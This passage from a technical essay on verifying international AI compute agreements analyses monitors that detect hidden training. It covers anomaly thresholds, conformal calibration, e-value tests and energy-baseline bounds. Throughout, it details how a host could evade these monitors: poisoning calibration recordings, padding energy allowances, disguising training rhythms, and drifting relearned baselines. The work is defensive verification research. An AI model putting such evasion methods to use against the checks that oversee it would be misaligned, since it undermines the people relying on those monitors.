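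Rejecting any archive that contains training is a good idea where permitted work never resembles it. But the verifier's knowledge of what training looks like comes from outside the archive, so this is no exception to the argument. Such screening is also hard to apply. Kimpson considers screening recordings with a classifier fitted elsewhere, but of the two versions built on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, one would reject an honest host's prefill and the other would accept the unthrottled run of hidden training. If the agreement allows small training runs, recordings of training do not prove cheating.

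More sensors may help, because adding a signal can increase d but never reduce it. The hardware test and the real training run might draw the same current while only the real run writes a new model to storage. A host that wants its recordings to match honest ones would then have to match them in every signal. The verifier can also use independent facts, such as the energy that the declared work uses when someone re-executes it. Measurements of the chip during the run cannot reveal a difference that lies only in what the host does with the results afterwards.

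The parties could instead agree to ban any work that produces sensor readings resembling those from training, whatever its purpose. That would remove the ambiguity, but honest hosts would have to give up hardware tests that produce such readings or run them only with inspectors present.

Screening is still useful. It can find mislabelled files, a training job that an engineer left in the archive by accident, and cheating by a careless host. It also forces a careful host to limit and shape its corruption of the data, which may leave later training less well hidden. But a clean result should not count as evidence that the host is honest. Slow corruption across successive updates is even harder to detect, because each new batch can look normal compared with the last.

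### What a small trusted sample changes

Charikar and colleagues' *semi-verified model* combines a large untrusted data set with a small number of verified readings. At least a share α = 1 − ε of the untrusted data is honest and comes from the same source as the verified readings. The rest can be anything, and α can be well below half.

The method has two stages. First, an algorithm examines the untrusted data and returns a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list is short because each candidate must be supported by a sizeable group of readings, and the data can contain only about 1/α such groups, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest. If a quarter of the data are honest, there will be a handful of candidates. Second, inspectors use the verified readings to pick out the right candidate. The number of verified readings needed grows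 only with the logarithm of the list's length, and in some problems one is enough. If the answer sought is an average and at least 51% of the data are honest, the list can have just one entry, which makes the second stage unnecessary.

For an average, the theorem limits the error of the best candidate to

C × σ × √(log(2/α) / α),

where σ measures the spread of honest readings and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. It also requires a data set of at least d/α readings, where d is the number of features. With Kimpson's 25 features and α at 10%, that is only 250 five-second windows, or about 21 minutes.

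The limit on the error is less encouraging. In the invented example, the monitor's permitted readings are spread evenly between 480 and 520 watts, which makes σ about 11.5 watts, and training draws 560 watts. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most about 19 watts with half the data honest, and 63 watts with a tenth honest. An error of 63 watts could raise the learned average from 500 watts to above the power drawn during training. An actual estimate could be much better, but a treaty monitor needs protection in the worst case.

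More recent work confirms that accuracy is the weak point. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms produced low-accuracy lists, so using verified data to choose from them also gave poor answers. The paper leaves open how accurate an estimate can be when the verified sample is small.

According to the same work, the approach is valuable when there are far fewer verified readings than features. But Kimpson's monitor uses only 25 features, and half an hour of witnessed recording yields 360 windows, which may be enough to fit a simple monitor to one workload without any archive. The archive would add more at a facility with many workloads, or with sensors that produce thousands of features.

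### Whether workload recordings meet the assumptions

The theorem requires the verified readings to come from the same distribution as the honest part of the archive. Witnessed recordings from a short visit may not meet this requirement, since readings of the same work vary from day to day. This is another reason for inspectors to record over several sessions.

Readings from the same run also resemble one another, so 360 windows from one session carry much less information than 360 independent ones. This matters for the verified sample, because that sample has to represent the honest data. It matters less for the untrusted data, because Charikar and colleagues show that their result depends only on how widely the honest data spread in any direction, not on whether the readings are independent.

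When a facility runs several workloads, treating them as one source makes σ large and the guarantee weak, because decode, prefill and idling look very different. It is better to treat each workload as a separate group. Charikar and colleagues prove that an algorithm can sort a mixture into groups even when some of the data are adversarial, provided the groups' averages are far enough apart. But a hidden training job would also form its own group, just as a rare permitted workload would. The verifier can tell which groups to accept only from verified recordings, so it needs at least one for each permitted workload. A small trusted sample can therefore reduce the hours of witnessed recording, but not the number of workloads that inspectors have to see.

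Finally, the guarantee covers averages and other problems solved by minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) measure of error. It does not cover an isolation forest or an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile. It also requires some honest data in the archive. If the host fabricated or relabelled all of it, α is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

A verifier can use the idea without relying on the theorem. It could sort the archive into groups of similar activity and compare each group with the witnessed recordings. Groups that match closely could go into the fit set to add examples of different hours and seasons. The threshold set would still contain only witnessed recordings. Inspectors would record the workloads in the unmatched groups on their next visit. If the host refused to run one of them in front of inspectors, the verifier could leave it out of the baseline and treat later alarms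 on it as grounds for investigation.

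## Setting an alarm threshold the host cannot raise

Even careful inspectors may miss some training while recording the data used to set the threshold, and Kimpson's threshold failed once 18 windows of training were mixed in with 340 clean ones. A verifier can make the threshold harder to raise by changing the rule that sets it. The main options differ in how much corrupted data they withstand and in their drawbacks.

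| Rule for setting the threshold | Corruption that defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One percentile of all the scores | A share equal to the false-alarm rate α | None |
| One percentile for each workload | The same share of one workload's recordings | The verifier must know which workload is running |
| A percentile with a safety margin | Anything beyond the margin | More false alarms |
| The median of several sessions' thresholds | A share α in most of the sessions | False alarms when sessions differ |
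| Evidence added up over many windows | About 25% | Slower alarms |
| Scrambled copies of the observed readings | No earlier recording to corrupt | Alarms on permitted work that has a rhythm |

### A separate threshold for each workload

Kimpson pooled the recordings of decode and idling and set the threshold at one percentile of all their scores, which lets an unusual workload raise the threshold for the others. The pooled threshold was 0.629, whereas idling alone would have given 0.641 and decode alone apparently 0.545. The hidden run closest to permitted work never scored below 0.658, so a separate threshold for decode would have widened the margin from 0.029 to 0.113. But the monitor would probably have flagged about 5% of decode windows instead of 0.6%.

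Separate thresholds would also have prevented the silent failure that occurred when the threshold set included idle time and the fit set did not, because the decode threshold would have stayed low enough to flag every co-location window.

However, this works only while the host claims to be running decode. The threshold for idle would still be too high to catch co-located training, so the host could train under it by claiming that the machine was idle. The verifier therefore needs to know which workload the host claims to be running at each moment and to check that claim against independent evidence. It could detect a false claim of idling from the size of the current. To tell decode from prefill, it would need further evidence, such as the host's committed log, checked by re-execution.

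Real servers also mix the two, reading new prompts while generating text for other users, so inspectors would have to record mixed serving as a separate workload. If the verifier has no labels, it has to accept any window that passes at least one threshold, so the loosest threshold applies to every window.

Separate thresholds do not protect against training in the recordings, and they can make training easier to hide. For the 170 decode windows in Kimpson's threshold set, nine windows of training would raise the threshold enough to hide training, half as many as the pooled set needed. The host could then claim to be running decode whenever it trained.

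### Conformal calibration

A method called *conformal calibration* gives the percentile rule an exact guarantee. As Araz and Spannowsky (2026) explain in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, it replaces each new score with its rank among the reference scores:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference windows. A small p means few of them looked as unusual as the new window. The monitor flags the new window if p is at most α.

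The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new window and the reference windows were equally likely to occur in any order. With 19 reference windows, the new window then has a one in twenty chance of having the highest score, which gives p = 5%. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate is at most α for any detector and any number of windows. Since p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n reference windows, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them, or 83 minutes of five-second windows.

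A host can break exchangeability because it decides what the chips do during the recording and afterwards. It could run permitted work erratically while inspectors record it, then smoothly once monitoring begins.

Exchangeability can also fail when nobody is cheating. Araz and Spannowsky studied a detector used to search for new particles in collider data. Its scores depended partly on mass, so when they calibrated it on events from one mass range and applied it to another, ordinary background looked like a discovery of about 46 standard deviations.

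They recommend testing the calibration on fresh data known to be normal, where the values of p should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A verifier could do this with newly witnessed permitted work. If the reference data contained training, there would be too few small values. But ordinary variation between days can also cause this, as it did for Kimpson's clean monitor.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee protects the host. It limits how often the monitor flags permitted work, and a monitor that never flagged anything would satisfy it.

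### What accidental contamination costs

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies reference data that contain a few outliers by accident. It proves that the outliers usually push the false-alarm rate below its target. For Kimpson's 340 clean windows and 18 training windows, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the false-alarm rate, instead of 5%.

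They then measured the lost detections on six image collections, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In the table, 1.96 means 1.96 times as many detections as with the contaminated data.

| Outliers in the reference data | False alarms with contaminated data | Detections with clean data | Detections after 50 checks | False alarms after blind trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.7% |
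| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 | 1.52 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 | 1.79 | 3.6% |

At 5% contamination, the detector lost about half its detections. Blind trimming, which discards the highest scores without examining them, also removed good data and caused too many false alarms. Having someone examine the 50 highest-scoring images and remove only the true outliers worked much better. Using only 50 randomly chosen, checked images was useless because the p-value could never fall below about 2%.

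Inspectors could examine the highest-scoring windows in the same way before they fix a threshold. The theorem behind the method allows them to check up to a fraction α of the reference data, or 17 of the 358 windows in Kimpson's contaminated set. Nearly all of those 17 would have been training. The inspectors would still have to establish what the chip was running in each window, perhaps by checking the host's committed log and re-executing the work. They would also have to keep in the reference data any window in which the host had run permitted work in a strange way, because that work was still permitted.

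### When the host chooses the contamination

Bashari and colleagues assume that nobody picked the outliers to do harm. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives the worst case when an adversary controls a share δ of the reference data. It studies prediction intervals, whose width depends on the same kind of percentile.

If δ is below α, the threshold can rise only until a fraction (1 − α)/(1 − δ) of clean scores fall below it. With α at 5% and δ at 4%, that fraction is 99%, so the monitor would flag 1% of permitted work instead of 5%. It would also miss any training that scored below the new threshold. The threshold reaches its breakdown point when δ equals α.

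Zhang and colleagues also examined a known correction, which replaces α with α(1 − δ) to keep false alarms within the target. They proved that no larger value guarantees this. But lowering α raises the threshold, so this correction also favours the host.

A verifier who worries about missed training needs to move the other way. The same worst case implies a setting of

α + δ − αδ,

which keeps the threshold at or below its clean level as long as the host has corrupted no more than δ. For a clean level of 5%, the verifier would use 9.75% to allow for δ = 5%, and 14.5% to allow for δ = 10%. If the data turn out to be clean, the monitor will flag permitted windows at those higher rates. The verifier also has to justify its choice of δ, for instance from the share of recording time that inspectors could not fully account for.

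*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a threshold that stays safe when an adversary alters a limited number of reference points, each by a limited amount. The limit on the size of each alteration is a poor assumption for a host that can run training in place of serving.

Another defence divides the reference data. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split 1,000 reference images into 22 parts and set a threshold from each. Their program accepted a label for a new image only if enough thresholds allowed it (at least 18 of the 22, by their formula). For a compute monitor, accepting a wrong label would correspond to accepting training as permitted work.

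They proved that, for more than 87% of new images, an adversary who corrupted 15 reference images could not add a label to the program's answer. With the vote, the answers still included the right label 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. Fifteen images are only 1.5% of the reference data, whereas defeating an ordinary threshold completely takes 10%. But the guarantee is stricter because it covers individual decisions, and an ordinary threshold can shift enough to miss some training long before it fails completely.

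It makes more sense for a verifier to divide the data by recording session. Suppose inspectors record nine half-hour sessions, set a 5% threshold from each and use the median. To raise the median, the host has to corrupt five sessions. If the inspectors had pooled the sessions, 13.5 minutes of training in one would have been enough. But a host that could train unnoticed in any session would need only 90 seconds in each of five, or 7.5 minutes in all. The median is therefore better than pooling against a host that rarely gets training past the inspectors, but worse against one that does so routinely. It also produces more false alarms on days when permitted work is unusually variable.

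### Tracking the rhythm of a whole facility

A meter on the facility's supply can gather evidence for hours, which allows a more tolerant rule than a threshold on single windows. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated facility where one large job had 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was inference in the permitted case and training in the prohibited case.

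In the simulated training, power dropped by roughly 30% whenever the chips paused to exchange results. The researchers modelled power during inference as fluctuating with no steady rhythm. Published measurements support their model of training, but the researchers have not checked the inference model against real power traces.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest score, which is the average strength along the path minus a penalty for every change of frequency. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds this path without trying them all. The best path through noise usually scores lower than the best path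 through a training run's readings.

With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the tracker detected all 200 simulated runs at drifts of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. The detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% with no drift to 23% at 0.4 hertz.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than a quarter of the five-minute windows. The strongest form hid 73% of them, but in tests on a small model the host needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

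The permitted traces that set the threshold included the eight small jobs. Leaving them out changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points, so a small amount of low-power training in the reference data does little harm. The danger is reference data from periods when training dominates the facility.

### Adding up evidence over a day

To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the five-minute scores in three steps:

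1. Compare each score with those of 5,000 separate windows of permitted work, and calculate p as in conformal calibration.
2. Convert p into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence, with the formula e = 1/(2√p).
3. Multiply the e-values together as they arrive, and raise the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window more unusual than all 5,000 has an e-value of about 35, so two such windows are enough to trigger an alarm. The most ordinary window has an e-value of one half. During permitted work, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is 1. By Ville's inequality, the product of the e-values then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

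The theorem assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, which may not be true at a real facility. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three alarms.

Against the strongest disguise, the test caught 44% of 200 training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Monitoring for longer would not have caught 25 of the 26 runs it missed, because their e-values did not grow on average.

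The 5,000 reference windows came from the simulation, so no host could corrupt them. Recording that many at a real facility would take more than 17 days. Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate how much training those recordings could contain before the test failed, but the amount follows from their formulas. If a share c of the reference windows scores higher than the hidden training, then p is at least c and e is at most 1/(2√c).

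| Share c | Time in the 5,000 windows | Highest possible e | Fewest windows to an alarm | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 hours | 5.00 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 5% | 21 hours | 2.24 | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 42 hours | 1.58 | 16 | 80 minutes |
| 20% | 83 hours | 1.12 | 62 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 25% | 104 hours | 1.00 | – | No alarm |

A threshold on single windows with α at 1% would fail at a contaminated share of about 1%. The daily test tolerates much more because it adds up many slightly unusual windows. However, the delays in the table are the shortest possible, and they assume that every window of hidden training scores higher than all the permitted work. A disguised run whose e-values barely grow even with clean data could escape detection with far less contamination.

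The host can also delay the alarm by running only permitted work at first. Permitted work typically shrinks the product by about 18% per window, so after a day the product would be around 10⁻²⁴. Even the most conspicuous training would then take 18 windows (90 minutes) to raise the alarm, instead of 10 minutes.

In the simulation, each test began when training began. A real verifier will not know when training starts, so it should restart the test regularly. Each restart adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. Daily restarts would cause at most about one false alarm every three years at each facility, and hourly restarts up to nine a year.

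### Thresholds from the observed trace itself

A threshold calculated from theory would need no recordings, but Kimpson and colleagues had no formula for the tracker's scores on permitted work. When they tried a formula for a simpler test, it produced 3.6 to 6 times as many false alarms as intended. They also mention generating *surrogates*, or altered copies, from each observed trace and taking the threshold from those, but they did not test this or specify how to make the copies.

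For the tracker, the verifier could make 999 copies of an observed trace, shifting the frequencies in each of the 36 frames by a different random amount. It would then score every copy and rank the original's score among them. A steady rhythm appears at similar frequencies in successive frames, so the shifts break up its path and the original should outscore nearly all the copies. If the trace contains only noise, the original should be equally likely to take any rank.

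Such a threshold does not depend on any earlier recording, so the host cannot corrupt it in advance. It depends on three assumptions: permitted work has no lasting rhythm, it favours no frequency, and the frames are independent. Overlapping frames are not independent, but the verifier could use frames that do not overlap.

The other assumptions may fail at an honest facility. If a power controller or a bulk evaluation job produces a steady rhythm, the shifts will remove it from the copies and the monitor will raise a false alarm. The verifier would at least notice this failure and could handle it with a list of exempt signals.

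Training can also raise its own threshold slightly, because its strong frequencies remain in the scrambled surrogates, where the tracker can sometimes join a few of them into a path. Surrogates would not help the single-chip anomaly detector, since scrambling a trace cannot show what the host's declared work looks like.

At the facility meter, a verifier could calculate one threshold from recordings and another from surrogates. If the threshold from the recordings is much higher, either the permitted work has a rhythm or the recordings contain training. Inspectors could ask the host to identify the source of the rhythm and switch it off while they watch the meter.

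## How much computing a padded energy baseline can hide

An alarm threshold helps a verifier judge what kind of work is running, for instance by detecting the regular pattern that training produces in a facility's power use. The energy check estimates how much computing took place. Its baseline is the energy the verifier accepts for each declared operation, so a host that pads this figure can use the difference for hidden work.

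*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, calculates how much hidden work this allows. Its measure, β, is the most hidden computing consistent with the meter readings, as a fraction of what the machine could do running the declared kind of work at full speed the whole time. For an Nvidia A100, β is 1.16 when the verifier can only read the meter and check the declared number format, so more than a whole machine's worth of computing could go undetected.

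The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution, that the host did the work it declared.

### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing uses more energy than multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used to multiply matrices of one size on an A100 in 60 configurations. Multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format used the least energy, 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much.

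Changing the number format changed energy use by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data values changed it by a factor of 1.88. Keeping the data in the chip's fast memory made a difference of only 4%, though it would probably matter much more in decode, where memory speed limits performance.

Checking the number format removes most of this range. In 16-bit arithmetic, the measured energy ran from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. A host could still calibrate with values that take 2.19 picojoules and later run the same number of operations on values that take 1.10.

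### The energy budget

Suppose the verifier watches a machine for a time T. The energy on the meter, E, has three parts:

E = r_dec C_dec + r_cov C_cov + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations, and C_cov is the number of covert ones. They use an average of r_dec and r_cov energy per operation, respectively. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the machine draws for anything other than computing, such as leakage current and cooling.

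The verifier knows C_dec and E but cannot see the other quantities. It has to allow for an honest host whose costs are as high as they can be, so it raises no alarm as long as

E ≤ r_hi C_dec + E₀,hi

where r_hi is the highest accepted cost of a declared operation and E₀,hi the highest accepted overhead. Putting the first equation into the second and solving for the hidden work gives

C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_dec) C_dec + (E₀,hi − E₀)] / r_cov

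The expression in square brackets is the spare energy. The host can hide the most work by running the declared operations at their lowest energy per operation (r_lo), minimizing overhead, and choosing the hidden operations that use the least energy per operation on the chip (r_min).

Now let C_max be the number of operations the machine could do in time T at its peak speed in the declared format, and let h = C_dec / C_max be the share of that capacity the declared work uses. Dividing by C_max turns the limit into a straight line:

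C_cov / C_max ≤ sh + b

s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_min

b = ΔE₀ / (r_min C_max)

Here ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead. The slope s depends on the verifier's uncertainty about how much energy declared work uses, and b depends on its uncertainty about overhead. A lower r_min makes both s and b larger, because each spare joule can then power more hidden operations.

### The capacity limit

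Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. The hidden work may use a faster number format, so let γ be the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared one. The most hidden work that fits is then (1 − h)γ, and the bound is whichever limit is lower:

β = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

More declared work gives the host more energy to hide behind but less time to use it. The host chooses h, so the verifier has to assume the worst value, which lies where the two limits meet:

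h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

This holds as long as b is less than γ, as it is in every case below.

### The worst case on an A100

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_hi | Highest cost of a declared 16-bit operation | 2.19 pJ |
| r_lo | Lowest cost of a declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 pJ |
| r_min | Lowest cost of a hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE₀ / T | Range of overhead power | 41.2 W |
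| C_max / T | Published peak speed, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations a second |
| γ | Peak speed in 8-bit relative to 16-bit | 2 |

Kimpson and colleagues found r_min by running a fixed declared job in ten-second periods, adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work and measuring the energy each extra operation used. For the overhead, they measured the chip's power draw in five idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and they widened that range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

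With these values, s is 2.14 and b is 0.26. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β = 1.16.

The same result can be expressed in joules. Over ten seconds, declared work at 42% of capacity comes to 1.31 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the verifier accepts 2.19 picojoules per operation and the host uses only 1.10, the host saves about 1,430 joules. Low overhead saves another 412 joules. At 0.51 picojoules per 8-bit operation, the total is enough energy for 3.6 × 10¹⁵ hidden operations, or 1.16 times what the chip could do in ten seconds of 16-bit work. The hidden work fits into the remaining 5.8 seconds because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

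Some assumptions behind the 1.16 bound favor the host. The chip did not reach its published peak speeds in these tests, and using the measured speeds lowers the bound to 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues also doubt that anyone could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. If the hidden work has to be 16-bit, the bound is 0.66.

The figure is also too low because the researchers could not control the chip's clock, which stayed within 3% of one speed throughout the main energy measurements. A host that controlled the clock could make the energy used by declared work vary more widely, and perhaps reduce the energy needed for hidden operations too.

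### Two runs with the same energy

The bound combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which a real machine may not be able to achieve all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much computing they could hide in practice, using pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. In the honest run, the chip did a set number of 16-bit operations on values that take more energy to process, then idled. In the cheating run, it did the same number of operations on values that take less energy and used the energy saved for 8-bit work. The cheating run passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

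With declared work at 10% of capacity, the honest run used about 1,291 joules and the cheating run 1,279, although the cheating run included hidden work equivalent to 0.19 of a machine. The hidden amount rose to 0.29 at 15% declared work and 0.41 at 21.6%, compared with the formula's maximum of 0.72 at 21.6%. In that last run, the repeat that used the most energy was below the alarm level by only 0.86% of the honest average.

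The demonstration hid 0.41 of a machine's computing from the meter, so the most a host can hide on this chip is at least that much. The calculated upper limit is 1.16 machines for the measured range of energy per operation. The demonstration's hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, so they did not amount to 0.41 of a machine of useful training. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model on real text, the more efficient of two versions used 2.54 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy hidden in the demonstration would have been enough for only about 0.09 of a machine.

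### What further checks add

The verifier can lower the bound by narrowing one of the ranges in the formula. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Change in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier checks the declared number format | Declared cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock and where the data sit | Narrower declared range | Not calculated |
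| The verifier re-executes the declared work | Range of declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layers | r_min rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a machine in use | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-execution confirms that the declared work took place and lets the verifier measure how much energy the work needs with the values the host actually used. The host can then no longer pad the baseline by calibrating on values that need more energy than the ones it runs. The remaining gap is the difference in energy use between the verifier's machines and the host's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume to be 0.05 picojoules per operation.

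The fourth row is an assumption about the host's aims. Inspecting declared work cannot establish how much energy hidden work uses, and the figure of 2.53 comes from just two versions of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. Kimpson and colleagues say they do not claim that all useful computing uses at least that much energy. A host that found a way to do useful work with less energy could hide more computing than the 0.071 figure suggests.

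The last row excludes the cold-chip case, because a machine that is busy throughout the period cannot have the overhead of one that has not started. Even then, overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trustworthy on-site measurement of overhead would lower β from 0.059 to 0.030. The overhead range would probably be wider at a real facility, because an external meter also measures the power used for cooling and lost in conversion.

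Even with a bound of 0.059, hidden computing could add up across a data centre. If each of 10,000 A100s hid that share of its capacity, together they would do 10²⁴ hidden operations in about two months. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above that size. This is only a rough estimate, because Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for many chips behind one meter, where the host can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

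### The missing clock reading

The second row shows the main obstacle to using these checks today. Running a chip at a higher clock speed generally requires a higher voltage, and the energy of an operation rises with the square of the voltage. Voltage can vary by roughly 10% either way, so an operation at the highest voltage uses about 1.5 times as much energy as one at the lowest. The researchers estimated this factor from chip physics because they could not vary the clock themselves.

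If the verifier re-executes the work at a different clock speed from the host, it measures the wrong energy use. A host could get the energy use at a high clock speed accepted as the baseline, then run permitted work at a lower one. Without a clock reading, re-execution leaves β at about 1, barely better than checking the number format alone.

Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to close this gap. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the host cannot falsify, the facility could lock its clocks under the agreement, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. No verifier can deploy any of these now. The antenna seems the most attractive in principle because it does not depend on the host's hardware or software. Until one of these methods works, every figure from 0.34 downwards applies only to a possible future monitor.

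### The price of padding

Kimpson and colleagues treat the 0.05 picojoules as an honest difference between two sets of machines. Treating it as padding that a host could request is an extrapolation, but the formula is the same. A host might request a larger allowance by saying that its chips run hotter than the verifier's or that its firmware is less efficient. The next table shows how much computing the host could hide if the verifier agreed. Except for figures already given, the values come from putting each allowance into the formula.

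| Allowance per declared operation | β after re-execution | β with all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pJ | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 pJ | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 pJ | 0.41 | 0.078 |
| 0.2 pJ | 0.54 | 0.114 |

Raising the allowance from 0.05 to 0.2 picojoules after re-execution therefore lets the host hide another fifth of a machine's computing. With all the conditions in place, the same increase nearly doubles the bound, and the 10,000 chips would need about one month for 10²⁴ hidden operations instead of two.

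The best evidence on how small the allowance could be comes from three more A100s. The researchers repeated their measurements on each, and the highest and lowest energies per operation agreed to within 2–3% between chips, which they convert to 0.02–0.04 picojoules per operation. A host with the same model of chip that asks for an allowance of 0.2 picojoules wants at least five times the measured spread, and should have to justify it.

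That evidence covers one chip model with one version of the driver software in one computing cluster. Nobody has measured how much chips of the same model differ when their cooling or firmware differs. Kimpson and colleagues use 0.2 as their example for chips from different makers. If the host designs its own chips, a verifier might have to accept an allowance of that size in good faith. The verifier could test the host's claim by running an identical job on its own chips and on a random selection of the host's, but it would again need to know the clock speed of both.

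The host can pad the overhead as well. By the same formula, accepting an extra 10 watts of overhead per chip raises the bound after re-execution from 0.34 to 0.40. Adding 0.04 picojoules to the allowance for each operation has about the same effect, but the extra overhead may be easier to justify because the host can plausibly attribute it to an old cooling system.

### Carmakers and the CO₂ baseline

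The European Union had to deal with inflated baselines when it changed its emissions test for cars. In 2020, carmakers still had to meet their CO₂ limits under the old test, the NEDC, but their results that year under a more realistic test, the WLTP, would help set the baseline for later limits. The regulation on car emissions (European Union, 2025) sets the 2025 target 15% below a 2021 reference value. High WLTP results in 2020 would therefore give a carmaker a looser limit in 2025 without counting against it under the 2020 rules.

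In July 2018, the European Commission reported signs that this was happening. Carmakers were declaring WLTP emissions 4.5% higher on average than the values measured in the tests, and up to 13% higher for some models (Müller, 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). The companies denied manipulating the results. Germany's industry association said reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive, and Volkswagen said independent institutes carried out its tests.

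The Commission also found evidence that manufacturers set up cars differently for the two tests. According to *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment that quotes the Commission's paper, some cars began the new test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. In others, the system that stops the engine at a standstill was switched off. The Commission put the effect at about 5%. In *Documents reveal*, Transport & Environment calculated that this and the inflated declarations together could have turned a 15% cut into one of about 6.5%.

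The European Commission addressed both practices that December in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018). The regulation required carmakers to report the measured value as well as the declared one for each new car registered in 2020. It also required any fuel-saving system meant to work during the tests to be running in both. If the authorities could not confirm that earlier tests had met the conditions, the carmaker had to repeat those tests under supervision.

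Declared values for 2020 still exceeded measured values by 4.8% on average, according to Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023) in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some of this gap may have been innocent, since carmakers also declare high values to avoid failing later checks on production cars. The gap didn't affect the 2025 target, because the law based it on measured values. That put the target at 93.6 grams per kilometre, 15% below the measured baseline. Using declared values would have put it at roughly 98, only about 11% below. But the targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, so the inflation loosened the limits for those four years.

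An AI verifier would need both parts of the remedy. Measuring the energy used by permitted work, instead of accepting the host's figure, protects against false declarations. But if the host deliberately wastes energy during the calibration run, even an accurate measurement will be too high, just as an accurate test of a car with a flat battery gives an inflated result. To address this, the agreement would have to require the same software, clock settings and kind of data during calibration as in ordinary operation, and let the verifier re-execute samples from both.

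## Updating the baseline when the facility's work changes

Even an accurate baseline goes out of date, because a data centre replaces its models, software and chips, and its cooling needs change with the seasons. A verifier that never updates the baseline will get alarms on permitted work. But if the monitor automatically updates the baseline from recent data, the host can shift it in small steps until prohibited training no longer raises an alarm. Using only data that raised no alarm does not prevent this, since each step can be too small to raise one.

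### What goes wrong when the baseline never changes

An anomaly detector with an old baseline usually fails by raising many false alarms. Kimpson's detector flagged 29% of decode from other days when its reference was only four minutes long, even though the model and the chip were the same. A new model could alter the readings far more. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of an industrial testbed whose behaviour changed so much between two sets of recordings that a detector trained on the older set became useless. Retraining on newer data solved the problem.

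A failure that sets off constant alarms still helps a cheating host if nobody fixes it, because inspectors may stop investigating the alarms or loosen the threshold.

An outdated energy baseline fails without raising an alarm. If a software update lets the machine do its declared work on less power, the host can use the power saved for undeclared work without exceeding the baseline, and has no reason to report the improvement. The verifier therefore has to re-measure how much energy the declared work uses from time to time, whether or not the host asks for a new baseline.

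### How quickly a relearning baseline can move

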